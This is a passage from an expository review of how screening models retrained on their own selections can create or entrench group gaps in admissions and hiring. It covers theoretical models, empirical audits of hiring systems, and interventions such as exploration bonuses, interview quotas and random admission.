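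Over the last 30 of 500 generations, the groups had nearly equal shares of places when there was no bonus. With an average bonus of 0.06, the leading group had about 60% of the places, and with 0.24 or more it often had over 70%. Adding places reduced this lead but didn't remove it. A lasting lead also appeared across a wide range of values for the benefit of college and for the random variation between generations.

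### Why the form of the bonus matters

In the urn, a large starting stock keeps identical groups close together. With the bonus, however, the size of the long-run gap doesn't depend on the population size, *N*. A large population only makes it less likely that the trailing group overtakes the leading one.

For ε = 0.03 and *N* people per group, the gap varies around its long-run level of 15 points with a standard deviation of about 0.55/√*N*. With 10 people per group, the standard deviation is 17 points, so the groups often swap places. With 1,000 per group, it is under 2 points, and a swap is practically impossible. Strictly, the gap is permanent only in an infinitely large population, but in a large finite one it could last longer than any real college.

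The result that any bonus is enough depends on giving a group that is ahead by one person the same bonus, ε, as a group that is far ahead. Suppose instead that the bonus is *k* times the lead. With α = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, each generation then multiplies a small gap by 0.86 + 0.7*k*, so the gap fades if *k* is below about 0.2. A group with a lead of 10 points would need a bonus of about 2 points to keep it.

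Pokharel and colleagues support the bonus with research on job networks, including a finding that Black Americans have smaller networks to help them find work, but they don't estimate ε from data. The bonus raises the ability of people who were never selected, so it differs from the effect Merton described, in which famous scientists got more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work.

The college already knows everyone's type, so it has no model to retrain. Pokharel and colleagues draw analogies to algorithms, comparing their random shocks to measurement noise and model error, and comparing the bonus to many institutions using similar algorithms that favour the same group. By contrast, GRADE's university feature raised the scores of later applicants from a university but did not make them better qualified. Applying the result to a screening model would require evidence that admitting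 some members of a group improves the prospects of those the model rejects.

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) also assumes that admissions help people who were not admitted, and it too finds that a group can be excluded. In its model, a group's average score falls by a fixed fraction each round and rises in proportion to the group's selection rate. In an example with 50 places for 300 people, a perfectly accurate selector takes the highest scorers, and the group with the slightly higher average eventually gets every place.

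Scarcity is essential to this outcome, because a high cutoff magnifies small differences between groups. From their equation, each round multiplies a small difference in averages by

1 − *a* + *a* ln(1/*f*),

where *a* is the fraction of its score that a group loses each round and *f* is the fraction of people selected. In their example, *a* is one half and *f* is one sixth, so a small difference grows by 40% per round. If more than about 37% of people got in, small differences would shrink instead.

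### When the applicant pool follows past admissions

Admissions can also change who applies. In Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, several colleges choose from the same pool, and a group's expected share of the applicants, θ, follows

θ<sub>next</sub> = θ + η(π − *s*).

Here *s* is the group's actual share of this year's applicants, π is its share of admitted students, and η is the strength of the response. The group sends more applicants next year if its share of admitted students is higher than its share of applicants this year.

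If both groups have the same distribution of scores and the colleges take the highest scorers, π equals *s* on average and the drift is zero, as in the neutral urn. An underrepresented group stays underrepresented, but its share does not tend to fall further.

Chance can still move the share. The simulations by Puranik and colleagues used 400 applicants, 140 places and η = 0.5. If the colleges had looked only at scores, random variation in scores would have changed the expected share of a group with 25% of applicants by about 1.5 percentage points per round. These changes continue if η stays constant, but if η shrinks over time, they die out and the share settles at a random level.

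A small difference in scores can steadily lower a group's expected share of the pool. In another simulation, the minority's average score was 4.9 and the majority's was 5, with standard deviations close to 1. Colleges that looked only at scores would select about 33% of minority applicants and 36% of majority applicants. The minority's expected share of the pool would start at 25%, fall by about 0.8 percentage points in the first round, and then keep falling. A screening model that underestimated the minority's scores by a similar amount would have the same effect, even if the groups were identical.

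Puranik and colleagues prove that the drift reverses if colleges give some weight to a target share for the minority. If the groups have equal score distributions and η shrinks slowly enough, the applicant pool converges to the target however small the weight is. In their simulations with unequal distributions, the final share depended on the weight.

Favouring a group can also backfire. In one variant, only the higher-scoring half of each college's students inspire others to apply. The top-ranked college admits extra minority applicants, which leaves fewer strong ones for the other colleges. Most minority students at those colleges are then in the lower-scoring half, so the minority's share of the pool falls over time. Puranik and colleagues found that the colleges could avoid this decline by choosing their students jointly.

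The direction of applicants' response to admission is an assumption in all these models. Puranik and colleagues report that earlier work by Zhang and others also considered the case where acceptance makes people less likely to stay qualified. That effect would reduce the lead of whichever group the college had favoured.

### Copying successful peers

*Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu) does include retraining. In its model, a bank scores everyone, refits its cutoff each round on the whole population and uses the same cutoff for every group. The groups are identical except that they start with different shares of qualified people. After each round, people may copy the choices of successful members of their own group. For example, if qualified friends get loans and do well, more people try to become qualified.

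The mathematics comes from evolutionary biology. Let *W*<sub>1</sub> be the average success of qualified people and *W*<sub>0</sub> that of unqualified people. Both are the same in every group, because everyone faces the same cutoff and equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores. If *s* is the qualified share of a group, its odds change by

*s*<sub>next</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>next</sub>) = (*W*<sub>1</sub>/*W*<sub>0</sub>) · *s*/(1 − *s*).

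Since *W*<sub>1</sub>/*W*<sub>0</sub> is the same for both groups, the ratio of their odds never changes. Suppose two groups of equal size start with 60% and 40% qualified, and the overall rate settles at 70%. The groups end with about 78% and 62% qualified, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to about 17.

Raab and Liu prove that a gap never closes when the system settles at an equilibrium of this kind. The cutoff depends only on the overall qualification rate, so any pair of group rates with the right average is an equilibrium. If an intervention changes the gap but not the average, the new gap lasts. The gap stays fixed, like a share in the neutral urn, but the starting conditions determine its size. Because the model has no random shocks, groups that start equal stay equal.

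The bank in this model learns the true relation between scores and qualification for everyone, including those it rejects, so selective labels do not contribute to the gap. The gap depends on people copying only members of their own group, which Raab and Liu call their most tenuous assumption. They expect even weak contact between groups to close the gap. If 2% of each group's members copied people from the whole population each round, a gap at equilibrium would halve in about 34 rounds.

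### Incentives to qualify

People may also consider beforehand whether becoming qualified is worth the effort. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how these decisions can make a belief about a group come true. In its model, workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. Employers then decide who gets the better of two jobs. They see each worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score, but not whether the worker is qualified.

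If employers believe that few members of a group are qualified, they require a higher signal from that group. Qualifying then does less to raise a worker's chance of getting the better job, so fewer workers in the group invest in becoming qualified, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct.

In an invented example, the signal *z* runs from 0 to 1, with density 2*z* for qualified workers and 2(1 − *z*) for unqualified ones. Employers gain as much from promoting a qualified worker to the better job as they lose from promoting an unqualified one, so they promote anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. If they believe that a fraction *b* of a group is qualified, they promote its members whose signal is at least 1 − *b*. Qualifying costs almost nothing for 10% of workers, 0.35 times the value of the better job for another 50%, and more than half that value for the rest.

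| | Employers believe 60% are qualified | Employers believe 10% are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Signal required | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the better job if qualified | 84% | 19% |
| Chance of the better job if unqualified | 36% | 1% |
| Gain in chance from qualifying | 48 points | 18 points |
| Workers who qualify | 60% | 10% |

Both beliefs are self-confirming, so two groups with the same abilities and costs can remain at 60% and 10%. Accurate data on every worker would support the low estimate, unlike in perpetual underestimation.

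Both levels are also stable. If employers believe that between 23% and 77% of a group is qualified, 60% of its workers qualify in the next round. If they believe the share is below 23% but above zero, 10% do. If employers update their beliefs each round from a random sample of 100 workers per group, chance would move a group from one level to the other in only about one round in 10,000. Employers' initial beliefs therefore matter far more than later sampling luck.

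Coate and Loury point out that a single employer can't break this pattern, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet. A rule that requires equal promotion rates may or may not break it. In the example, if group B is a tiny minority, employers would have to lower the signal they require of B from 0.9 to about 0.22. Qualified workers from B would then have a 95% chance of the better job, and unqualified ones a 61% chance. Qualifying would raise a worker's chance by 34 percentage points, just short of the 35 needed to persuade most workers, so the share of B who qualify would stay at 10%.

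Coate and Loury call this a patronising outcome and identify conditions under which equal promotion rates must eliminate the stereotype. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears. In the patronising case, participants invested more than the theory predicts and moved away from the predicted outcome.

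### One refitted rule for two different groups

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends this account to machine learning. In its model, an institution refits one rule for both groups each round, and people decide whether to become qualified after seeing how the rule treats their group. Both groups face the same costs of becoming qualified, but the same qualification shows up differently in their application files.

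Microsoft Research illustrates the loop with SAT scores. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. If the college sets its cutoff at 1400, some qualified students in the first group miss it, so fewer people in that group find it worthwhile to qualify. The college then sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises the cutoff to 1500, which weakens the first group's incentive further.

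Liu and colleagues also analyse a case in which neither group has an advantage. The groups are equal in size, but a different combination of features identifies the qualified people in each. The angle between the two combinations measures how much the groups differ. Suppose this angle is 45 degrees, costs are spread evenly, and a rule that judged everyone perfectly would lead 80% of either group to qualify. A rule fitted perfectly to group A then leads 80% of A and 40% of B to qualify. A rule halfway between the two combinations leads 60% of each group to qualify.

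If the institution gains more by admitting a qualified person than it loses by admitting an unqualified one, the compromise is unstable. The best rule is then the one that fits the group with more qualified people, so any lead determines the next rule. That rule strengthens the leading group's incentive and weakens the other's. Liu and colleagues note that sampling noise makes small leads unavoidable in practice. Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to producing a chance gap that retraining makes permanent. More data shrinks the first lead but not the final gap, which is 40 points in the example.

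If the institution in the same system loses more by admitting an unqualified applicant than it gains by admitting a qualified one, it instead chooses the rule that fits the group with fewer qualified people. That group then overtakes the other by the next round. Each group's qualification rate alternates between 80% and 40%, and the groups swap places every time the institution refits the rule.

Separate rules for each group remove both problems in this example, because each rule classifies its group's members perfectly, and 80% of each group qualifies. If no rule can classify a group's members perfectly, however, separate rules can keep that group's qualification rate low, much like group B's in the employers' example.

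## What data from real hiring systems show

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in data, business and financial analysis. They worked out whom a screening model would have picked for interviews if it had been retrained on its own earlier picks.

### Replaying one company's applications

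The company's recruiters use only the application to decide whom to interview, and they reject about 95% of applicants. About one interview in ten leads to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, so the replay starts from an existing gap. It can show whether retraining widens that gap, but not whether luck alone would have created a gap between identical groups.

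The label records whether an interviewed applicant received an offer and accepted it. This is an outcome label, though an offer also depends on managers' judgment and any prejudice they have. Li and colleagues trained their models only on people the recruiters had interviewed. They decided against using decision labels or hybrid labels, so the replay doesn't test the kinds of loop that a Pólya urn describes best.

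The starting model was a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its weights. Li and colleagues trained it on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, using education, work history, race, gender and other features. It was modestly accurate, ranking an interviewee who was hired above one who wasn't 64% of the time.

Li and colleagues then ran the model on the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 onward, in rounds of 100. The model picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed in the same period. After each round, they added the outcomes of its picks to the training data and refitted the model.

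This procedure has a major limitation, because the company knew an applicant's outcome only if a recruiter had interviewed that person. If the model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five.

### What updating changed

The published paper compares the recruiters with an updated model and a model that has an exploration bonus. A draft, *Hiring as Exploration* by Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), also includes a fixed model, which is not updated after 2017. An earlier draft, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), includes a fixed model too, and the starting model in that draft combined a penalised regression with a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The models' hiring rates are estimates.

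| | Recruiters | Fixed model | Updated model | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of picks, 2020 draft | 10% | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Black and Hispanic share of picks, 2021 draft | 10% | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| Black and Hispanic share of picks, published paper | 9.4% | not included | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Picks who would be hired, 2020 draft | 10% | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Picks who would be hired, 2021 draft | 10% | 24% | 35% | 33% |
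| Picks who would be hired, published paper | 10% | not included | 32% | 27% |

Replacing the recruiters with the fixed model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 10% to 2%. Updating the model then raised it to 5%. The recruiters interviewed about 4.4% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 5.9% of everyone else, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap is about 5.5 points with the fixed model and about 4 with the updated one. It widened when the fixed model replaced the recruiters, before the model had any picks of its own to learn from, and retraining partly closed it.

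Updating had a less consistent effect on women. In the 2021 draft, their share of the picks fell from 42% under the fixed model to 40% under the updated one. In the 2020 draft, which used the other starting model, their share rose from 41% to 50%. Both drafts use the same company's applications, so the effect of retraining on a group can depend on the type of model.

The replay is weak evidence about the long run, mainly because the model's picks added little to its data. If the recruiters had interviewed those picks at their average rate of 5.7%, the replay would have added only about 130 outcomes to the original 2,617. Almost all of the updated model's data would still have come from people chosen by recruiters before 2018. In live use, a model would get an outcome for each of its roughly 2,300 picks, and those picks would soon make up nearly half of the data.

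The rise from 2% to 5% also amounts to only about 70 people. In the published paper, Li and colleagues report no sign that the updated model or the model with the bonus learned during these 16 months. So the replay contains no evidence of a runaway loop, but it also doesn't show that retraining reliably repairs a gap.

Li and colleagues note that firms commonly train a model once and keep using it, so many employers don't have this loop. A fixed model can put a group at a disadvantage for years, but it doesn't get worse by learning from its own decisions.

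### Estimating what would have happened to people without interviews

We know the race of everyone the models picked, so the shares in the table can be calculated directly. Recruiters never interviewed many of these people, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates using the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed.

This is inverse-probability weighting, which can also correct police records for the number of patrols. If the recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each person they interviewed counts as twenty applicants.

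The method fails if recruiters can spot strong applicants from something the data don't contain, because the people they interviewed would then be better than the similar applicants they passed over. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigns applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters are much stricter than others. If recruiters could see hidden strengths, the few applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't.

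The same random assignment allows a comparison that needs no estimates for people without interviews. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the updated model and 5.6% of those with low scores. With standard errors of 2.3 and 1.3 points, this difference could be due to chance. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of the high scorers and 13.9% of the low scorers, a difference too large to be due to chance.

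The clearest evidence that the updated model predicted hiring better than recruiters comes from people who were all interviewed. Li and colleagues built another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences and compared the top halves of the two models' rankings. Of the people who were only in the updated model's top half, 17% were hired, compared with 7% of those who were only in the imitation's.

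However, Black and Hispanic applicants made up almost six times as large a share of the picks when the model had an exploration bonus. Its estimated hiring rate was still far above the recruiters', so better predictions did not require such a low Black and Hispanic share.

### The exploration bonus

The exploration model starts with the same predictions as the updated model but adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score. The bonus is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data, so two people with the same predicted chance of being hired get different scores if the data include many people like one of them and few like the other.

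Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, and in the 2021 draft work history accounted for more of the variation in bonuses than demographics did. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of the model's picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above their share of the recruiters' picks.

Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the model pick each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Only about 10% of those picks would have been hired. They suspect the quota did poorly because they applied it within every 100 applications. The model had to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether it contained several strong ones or none. A college that considers all its applicants together wouldn't have this problem.

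If the exploration model had overestimated Black and Hispanic applicants, their share of those selected should have fallen as results came in. It stayed roughly constant over the 16 months, but the model received few new outcomes, so it had little chance to correct an overestimate.

Li and colleagues also ran a simulation that kept the real résumés but replaced the outcomes, so that Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily during 2018 until all of them would have been hired. Every applicant now had an outcome, which gave the models more to learn from. The researchers then had versions of each model from different dates score the same group of applicants from early 2019, so any change in who was picked came from the models and not from the applicants.

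The exploration model quickly selected more Black applicants. The updated model eventually did too, but much later, because it selected so few at first. It therefore did not underestimate them permanently, probably because some members of an underestimated group can still score highly when judged on a full résumé.

The simulated improvement was extreme, though, because real applicants are never certain to be hired. A group whose prospects improved by a few points would give the updated model a much weaker signal.

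### One vendor's models across 1,746 positions

Larger datasets show how unequal screening can be, but measuring a gap once can't show how it arose. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, built the models that screened all of these applications for 156 employers.

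Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random profiles in its database. The model recommended applicants whose play looked more like the staff's. On average it recommended 58% of all applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest without human review.

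Bommasani and colleagues looked for adverse impact, a standard that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. A group faces adverse impact when its selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, so the vendor passes the 80% threshold.

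Testing each position separately, as US guidelines require, changes the result. After a correction for the large number of tests, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 14.74%. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so these figures cover only those who did.

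A common cause, such as the make-up of the employers' existing workforces, is a more likely explanation for this than chance in the training data. A model trained on only fifty employees might favour one group by accident, but such accidents should disadvantage each group some of the time. Adverse impact against White applicants appeared in only 0.5% of positions, even though there were more White applicants than Black ones and small differences are easier to detect in larger groups.

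Bommasani and colleagues describe a training method that uses current staff as positive examples, not the applicants the models recommended. The study therefore doesn't document a system retrained on its own decisions. A slower loop is possible if an employer hires people its model recommended and then has the model rebuilt, because those people are now current staff. Detecting this loop would require comparing successive models for the same position. The 25.87% figure pools four years of applications, so it can't show whether the gap was growing, shrinking or constant.

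One bad session could hurt an applicant's chances with many employers, because most of the games are the same for every employer and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for any further application within 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten. If every application had independently faced the average 42% chance of rejection, that would have happened to about 0.02%. Some of the excess must reflect lasting differences between people. Individual bad luck mostly averages out within a large group, as with the research grants.

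### A gap that narrowed in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports a series of measurements over time from Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. It audits about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, read the profiles it returns and draw up a shortlist for the employer.

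In 2017, the shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to about 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because each vacancy drew more applicants.

The fall in the overall rate doesn't explain the whole change in the gap. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.2 points. If scores were bell-shaped, the 2017 rates of roughly 21% for men and 15% for women would put their average scores a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and raising the cutoff until only 9% of candidates passed would have left a gap of about 4 points. So something else probably changed too, perhaps the candidates, the vacancies, the analysts' habits or the platform.

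Galdón-Clavell found no record that the system was retrained, on the agency's own decisions or any other data, or that anyone deliberately tried to reduce the gap. Employers did not systematically report back on the people they received. TalentClue, the vendor, keeps its matching method secret, so Barcelona Activa couldn't tell whether the method had changed.

An auditor who measured the gap only in 2017 could easily have thought it was permanent, while one who measured it only in 2022 might not have realized it had ever been large. Even repeated measurements don't identify the mechanism, because a gap can change a great deal without any known feedback from past selections.

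The results also differed between vacancies in ways that can't be seen in the total. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men reached a shortlist. For lower-paid jobs there was no significant difference. If the mix of vacancies changes from year to year, the overall gap can change even when women and men are treated as before in every type of job.

### Bias that a model inherits

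A computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1980s is often cited as an example of a model learning from past selections. The program was designed to reproduce the choices of the school's admissions staff, and it marked down women and people with names that looked non-European. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had discriminated.

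Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool became public in 2018. Amazon had trained it on résumés received over the previous ten years, most of them from men. Li and colleagues note that it penalised résumés containing the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

In both cases, the human record was biased before the model made any decisions. A single round of training is enough to copy that bias, and correcting the record would prevent it. Neither case is evidence of feedback after deployment, in which a later version of the model is more biased than an earlier one because of what the earlier one selected.

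Both processes can occur in the same system, but the order of events helps to distinguish them, because a gap in the first version of a model can't come from that version's own selections. In the replay of the Fortune 500 applications, the first version already had the largest gap. It picked a much smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, so it did more than copy their choices. The model was trained to predict hiring, and the groups' records in the company's data differed at the hiring stage too.

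### The records that would settle the question

A direct test would follow the same screening model through many refits in live use. It would need four kinds of record:

- The score that each version gave to every applicant, including those rejected, along with the applicant's group, the decision and any human override.
- The training window, the label and the cutoff or number of places at each refit.
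- Outcomes for a random sample of the people whom the model would have rejected.
- The scores that a frozen copy of the first version would have given to each new pool.

Comparing the current model with the frozen copy separates changes in the model from changes in the applicants. If the gap grows under both versions, the pool or the number of places has changed. If it grows only under the current version, refitting the model caused the growth. Li and colleagues make the same comparison between fixed and updated models in their drafts, and it would have helped in Barcelona. The comparison can't detect a loop in which admissions change who applies or how well prepared they are, because both versions face the same altered pool. Researchers would have to compare colleges or employers that made different selections to detect that loop.

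Lenders are well placed to collect the missing outcomes because they can approve some applicants they would normally reject and see who repays. Cases like D'Amour's, where loan officers accepted people a model would have refused, are a weaker substitute. The officers presumably had reasons for saying yes, so these borrowers may be safer than others with the same score. Choosing which applicants to approve at random avoids this problem.

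The cost depends on how wrong the model is. For example, a lender might lose nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and approve 400 randomly chosen applicants from one group whose predicted chance of repaying is 80%. If the prediction is right, the lender loses about as much as 400 repaid loans would earn. If the group's true rate is 90%, the lender breaks even and learns that it has underestimated these applicants by ten points. With 400 loans, the standard error is about 2 points, so a ten-point error would be obvious.

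A single lender or college still shows only one run of the process. If its gap settles at 10 points, we can't tell whether it settled there by chance or would return to 10 points after a correction. The institution could refit the model many times on different random samples of its early data and see how widely the later gaps vary. It could also change the gap deliberately and see whether it returns to 10 points.

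The test must also last long enough, and the share of training data that comes from the model's own selections is a better measure of that than the number of refits. The replay of the Fortune 500 applications had about 400 rounds, but the model's own picks may have added only 5% to its training data. At a college that keeps only the last four years of admissions, the share reaches 100% after four years. A college that keeps 50 years of earlier files and admits the same number of students each year needs another 50 years to reach half.

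## Interventions and how long they must last

A temporary measure also tests why a gap exists. If the gap stays closed after the measure ends, the system's own selections were keeping it open. If the gap returns, either something outside the training data keeps recreating it, or the measure was too weak to move the group past a tipping point.

### Choosing by the upper confidence bound

Perpetual underestimation lasts because the college stops collecting data about a group. An upper-confidence-bound rule prevents this by ranking candidates by the highest value that the data still make plausible, instead of by the best estimate. Suppose a college has one place left and two candidates, and knows only their groups' records:

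| | Candidate from A | Candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| Past admissions from the group | 400 | 16 |
| Share who succeeded | 60% | 50% |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Upper bound (two standard errors above) | 64.9% | 75% |

A greedy college picks A now and every time after, while a college using the upper-bound rule picks B. If students from B keep succeeding half the time, B's upper bound falls below A's after about 30 more admissions, and the college goes back to A. If B's true rate is also 60%, the college keeps choosing B until the two records are about equally long. Standard versions of the rule also widen every interval slowly as decisions accumulate, so the college eventually tries a neglected group again.

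Komiyama and Noda apply this rule to individual applicants. For each group, they calculate a range of plausible weights for characteristics such as grades. A candidate's index is the highest skill that any weights in the range would predict. As in the replay of the Fortune 500 applications, a candidate with unusual characteristics gets a larger bonus.

In the model, each firm hires only one worker, so later firms get the benefit of the new data. To make firms follow the rule, the government pays them a subsidy equal to the difference between the index and the estimate. In the example, the subsidy would be 25 points for hiring B and 4.9 for hiring A. A college that admits students every year benefits from its own data, so it has more reason to explore without a subsidy.

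Komiyama and Noda prove that the total loss from poor choices and the total subsidy both grow no faster than about √*N*, where *N* is the number of hires. If the number of hires grows a hundredfold, each total grows at most about tenfold. This holds even when applicants' characteristics hardly vary and an underestimated group is therefore unlikely to recover without help.

### When to stop the subsidy

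Some uncertainty always remains, so this subsidy never quite ends. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a hybrid rule, which stops paying for a candidate once the bonus falls below

*a* · σ<sub>*x*</sub> · |θ̂|.

Here σ<sub>*x*</sub> is the standard deviation of applicants' characteristics, |θ̂| is the size of the estimated weights, and *a* is a number the government chooses. With *a* = 1, the subsidy stops when the uncertainty about a candidate is no larger than the typical difference in predicted skill between members of the group. After that, applicants vary enough that the group continues to get the hires needed to keep correcting the estimate.

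The total loss still grows no faster than about √*N*, while the total subsidy stays nearly constant no matter how many hires follow. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per opening, the hybrid rule also led to better hires than the permanent one. Komiyama and Noda think the permanent rule explored the minority more than necessary.

Stopping at the wrong time can greatly raise the limit on the subsidy. In their formulas, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.5, which delays the end, more than doubles that limit but reduces the limit on the loss by about 17%. Raising *a* to 2, which brings the end forward, more than doubles both limits. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2020), in which the effects of affirmative action were short-lived if it ended before people had changed their beliefs.

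### Interview quotas

Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule, an interview quota that began in American football and that Amazon and Facebook later adopted in some form. In their version, a firm interviews two finalists, one of whom must come from the minority. The interview reveals something about each finalist that the application didn't, so a minority finalist can get the job despite a low initial estimate. The firm then learns from the hire. If interviews reveal little, the underestimated finalist rarely gets the job and the quota helps little.

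Even when firms know exactly how to judge both groups, the quota can deny an interview to one of the two best applicants. With ten majority and two minority applicants of equal average skill, this happens in 68% of openings, because the two best applicants both come from the majority. Without any policy, a firm that never hires from the minority misses the best applicant in 17% of openings.

In the simulations, a permanent quota caused a larger total loss than no policy. A quota that ended after 100 of the 1,000 hires reduced the loss and made hiring fairer. Baek and Makhdoumi cite another model, by Farajollahzadeh and co-authors, in which the Rooney Rule can fail when firms compete for the same applicants.

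### Short and drastic or long and mild

Baek and Makhdoumi conclude instead that a short, large increase in hiring from an excluded group can end its exclusion permanently, but a small increase can fail no matter how long it lasts.

In this example, a group has 600 applicants a year, the firm currently hires none of them, and the group's tipping point in the model is about 25 hires. The table shows what the model's equations predict for two measures, ignoring chance.

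| | 20 hires a year for 20 years | 30 hires in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Total hires under the measure | 400 | 30 |
| Noise variance when the measure ends (tipping point 2.0) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Hires in the next six years | 18, 16, 13, 8, 2, 0 | 31, 32, 32, 33, 34, 35 |
| Hires per year in the long run | 0 | 40 |

The smaller programme succeeds because the firm's accuracy in this model depends only on its latest hires. Twenty hires a year therefore never add up to enough to bring the noise below the tipping point.

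The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model keep all their data, so they learn far more from 400 hires than from 30. Error usually falls with the square root of the number of hires, so the error after 400 hires is less than a third of the error after 30, however many years the hiring took. Baek and Makhdoumi point out this difference themselves: in models that keep all past data, hiring 100 people at once is equivalent to hiring one in each of 100 rounds.

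The right advice for a college therefore depends on its training window and on how quickly its records go out of date. When a college keeps every file and the old ones remain informative, a mild programme can succeed if it lasts long enough. A college that retrains on only the last few years must admit enough people from the group within that window.

A drastic measure also takes longer to work when the memory is longer. In one extension, Baek and Makhdoumi let the new noise variance be a weighted average of the old variance and the variance implied by the latest hires. Suppose the group above starts with a variance of 5 and the firm hires 60 of its members a year. The measure then needs one year if only the latest hires count, but five years if they get a weight of one quarter.

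Chance is a reason to do more than the minimum. After a single year with 30 hires from the group, the firm would expect to hire about 31 the next year, but about one time in six it would hire 25 or fewer by chance. After a year with 60, it would expect to hire about 53, and a fall to 25 would be very unlikely.

### Matching the other group's hiring rate

A firm usually doesn't know where the tipping point is, but Baek and Makhdoumi prove that it can use another group as a guide. If group A is at its good steady state, hiring from group B at A's rate for one round is enough to bring B to its own good steady state, if B has one.

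If B is no larger than A, the hiring rate in B's good steady state is no higher than A's, so matching A's rate produces at least as many hires as B needs. If B is larger, matching A's rate produces more hires from B than from A. The number of hires from A is already enough to keep A safe, and a larger group can tolerate more noise.

Temporarily matching the groups' hiring rates doesn't make them equal for good. Suppose A has 6,000 applicants and a stable hiring rate of 15.2%, and B has 600 applicants. The firm matches A's rate for one year by hiring 91 people from B. Once the measure ends, B's rate falls and settles at 6.7%, or 40 hires a year. B is no longer excluded, but a gap of 8.5 percentage points remains because B is smaller.

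A group of 500 has no good steady state at this cutoff. If the firm hires 15.2% of the group's applicants for one year and then ends the intervention, the group's hiring falls back to practically zero within ten years. Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that if matching fails, no temporary reduction in noise can succeed.

The firm would then have to change something permanently. It could lower the cutoff, keep spending more on assessing the group, or use data from other groups if those data are accurate enough. It could also pool four years of records. If the records stayed equally informative over that time, the group of 500 would count as 2,000 in the formula, and a group of that size has a good steady state. Several colleges could get the same benefit by pooling their records.

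The guarantee also assumes a fixed cutoff. If places are scarce and their number is fixed, equal rates may not prevent the smaller group from being excluded. If a drastic measure leaves the other group with a low enough rate, the equations imply that that group will be excluded instead.

### Random admissions and weighting

An upper-bound rule finds neglected applicants by tracking uncertainty, but a college that simply admits everyone above a cutoff needs another way to learn about those below it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi et al.) credits Kilbertus and co-authors (2020) with showing that, when outcomes are visible only for accepted people, decisions must be partly random to avoid making bias worse.

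Random admission also gives each applicant a known chance of entering the data, so the college can weight the outcomes by the inverse of that chance, as in the correction for police patrols. Suppose 200 people from a group apply. The college admits the 40 above its cutoff, and 32 of them succeed. It also admits 16 of the other 160 at random, and 8 of those succeed. The unweighted success rate is 40 out of 56, or 71%. But each of the 16 represents ten applicants, so the estimate for the whole group is

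(32 + 8 × 10)/200 = 56%.

This estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the college had admitted only 4 of the 160 at random, each would represent 40 applicants and the standard error would be about 20 points. If it had admitted none, there would be nothing to weight, and more data from above the cutoff would not help.

Valdrighi and colleagues reduce very large weights by combining data from all earlier versions of the model. If an applicant has a 5% chance of acceptance under each of four versions, the chance of acceptance under at least one is 18.5%. The method assumes that the same characteristics keep predicting the same outcomes, and it doesn't help with applicants whom every version would reject.

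### Retraining for the worst case

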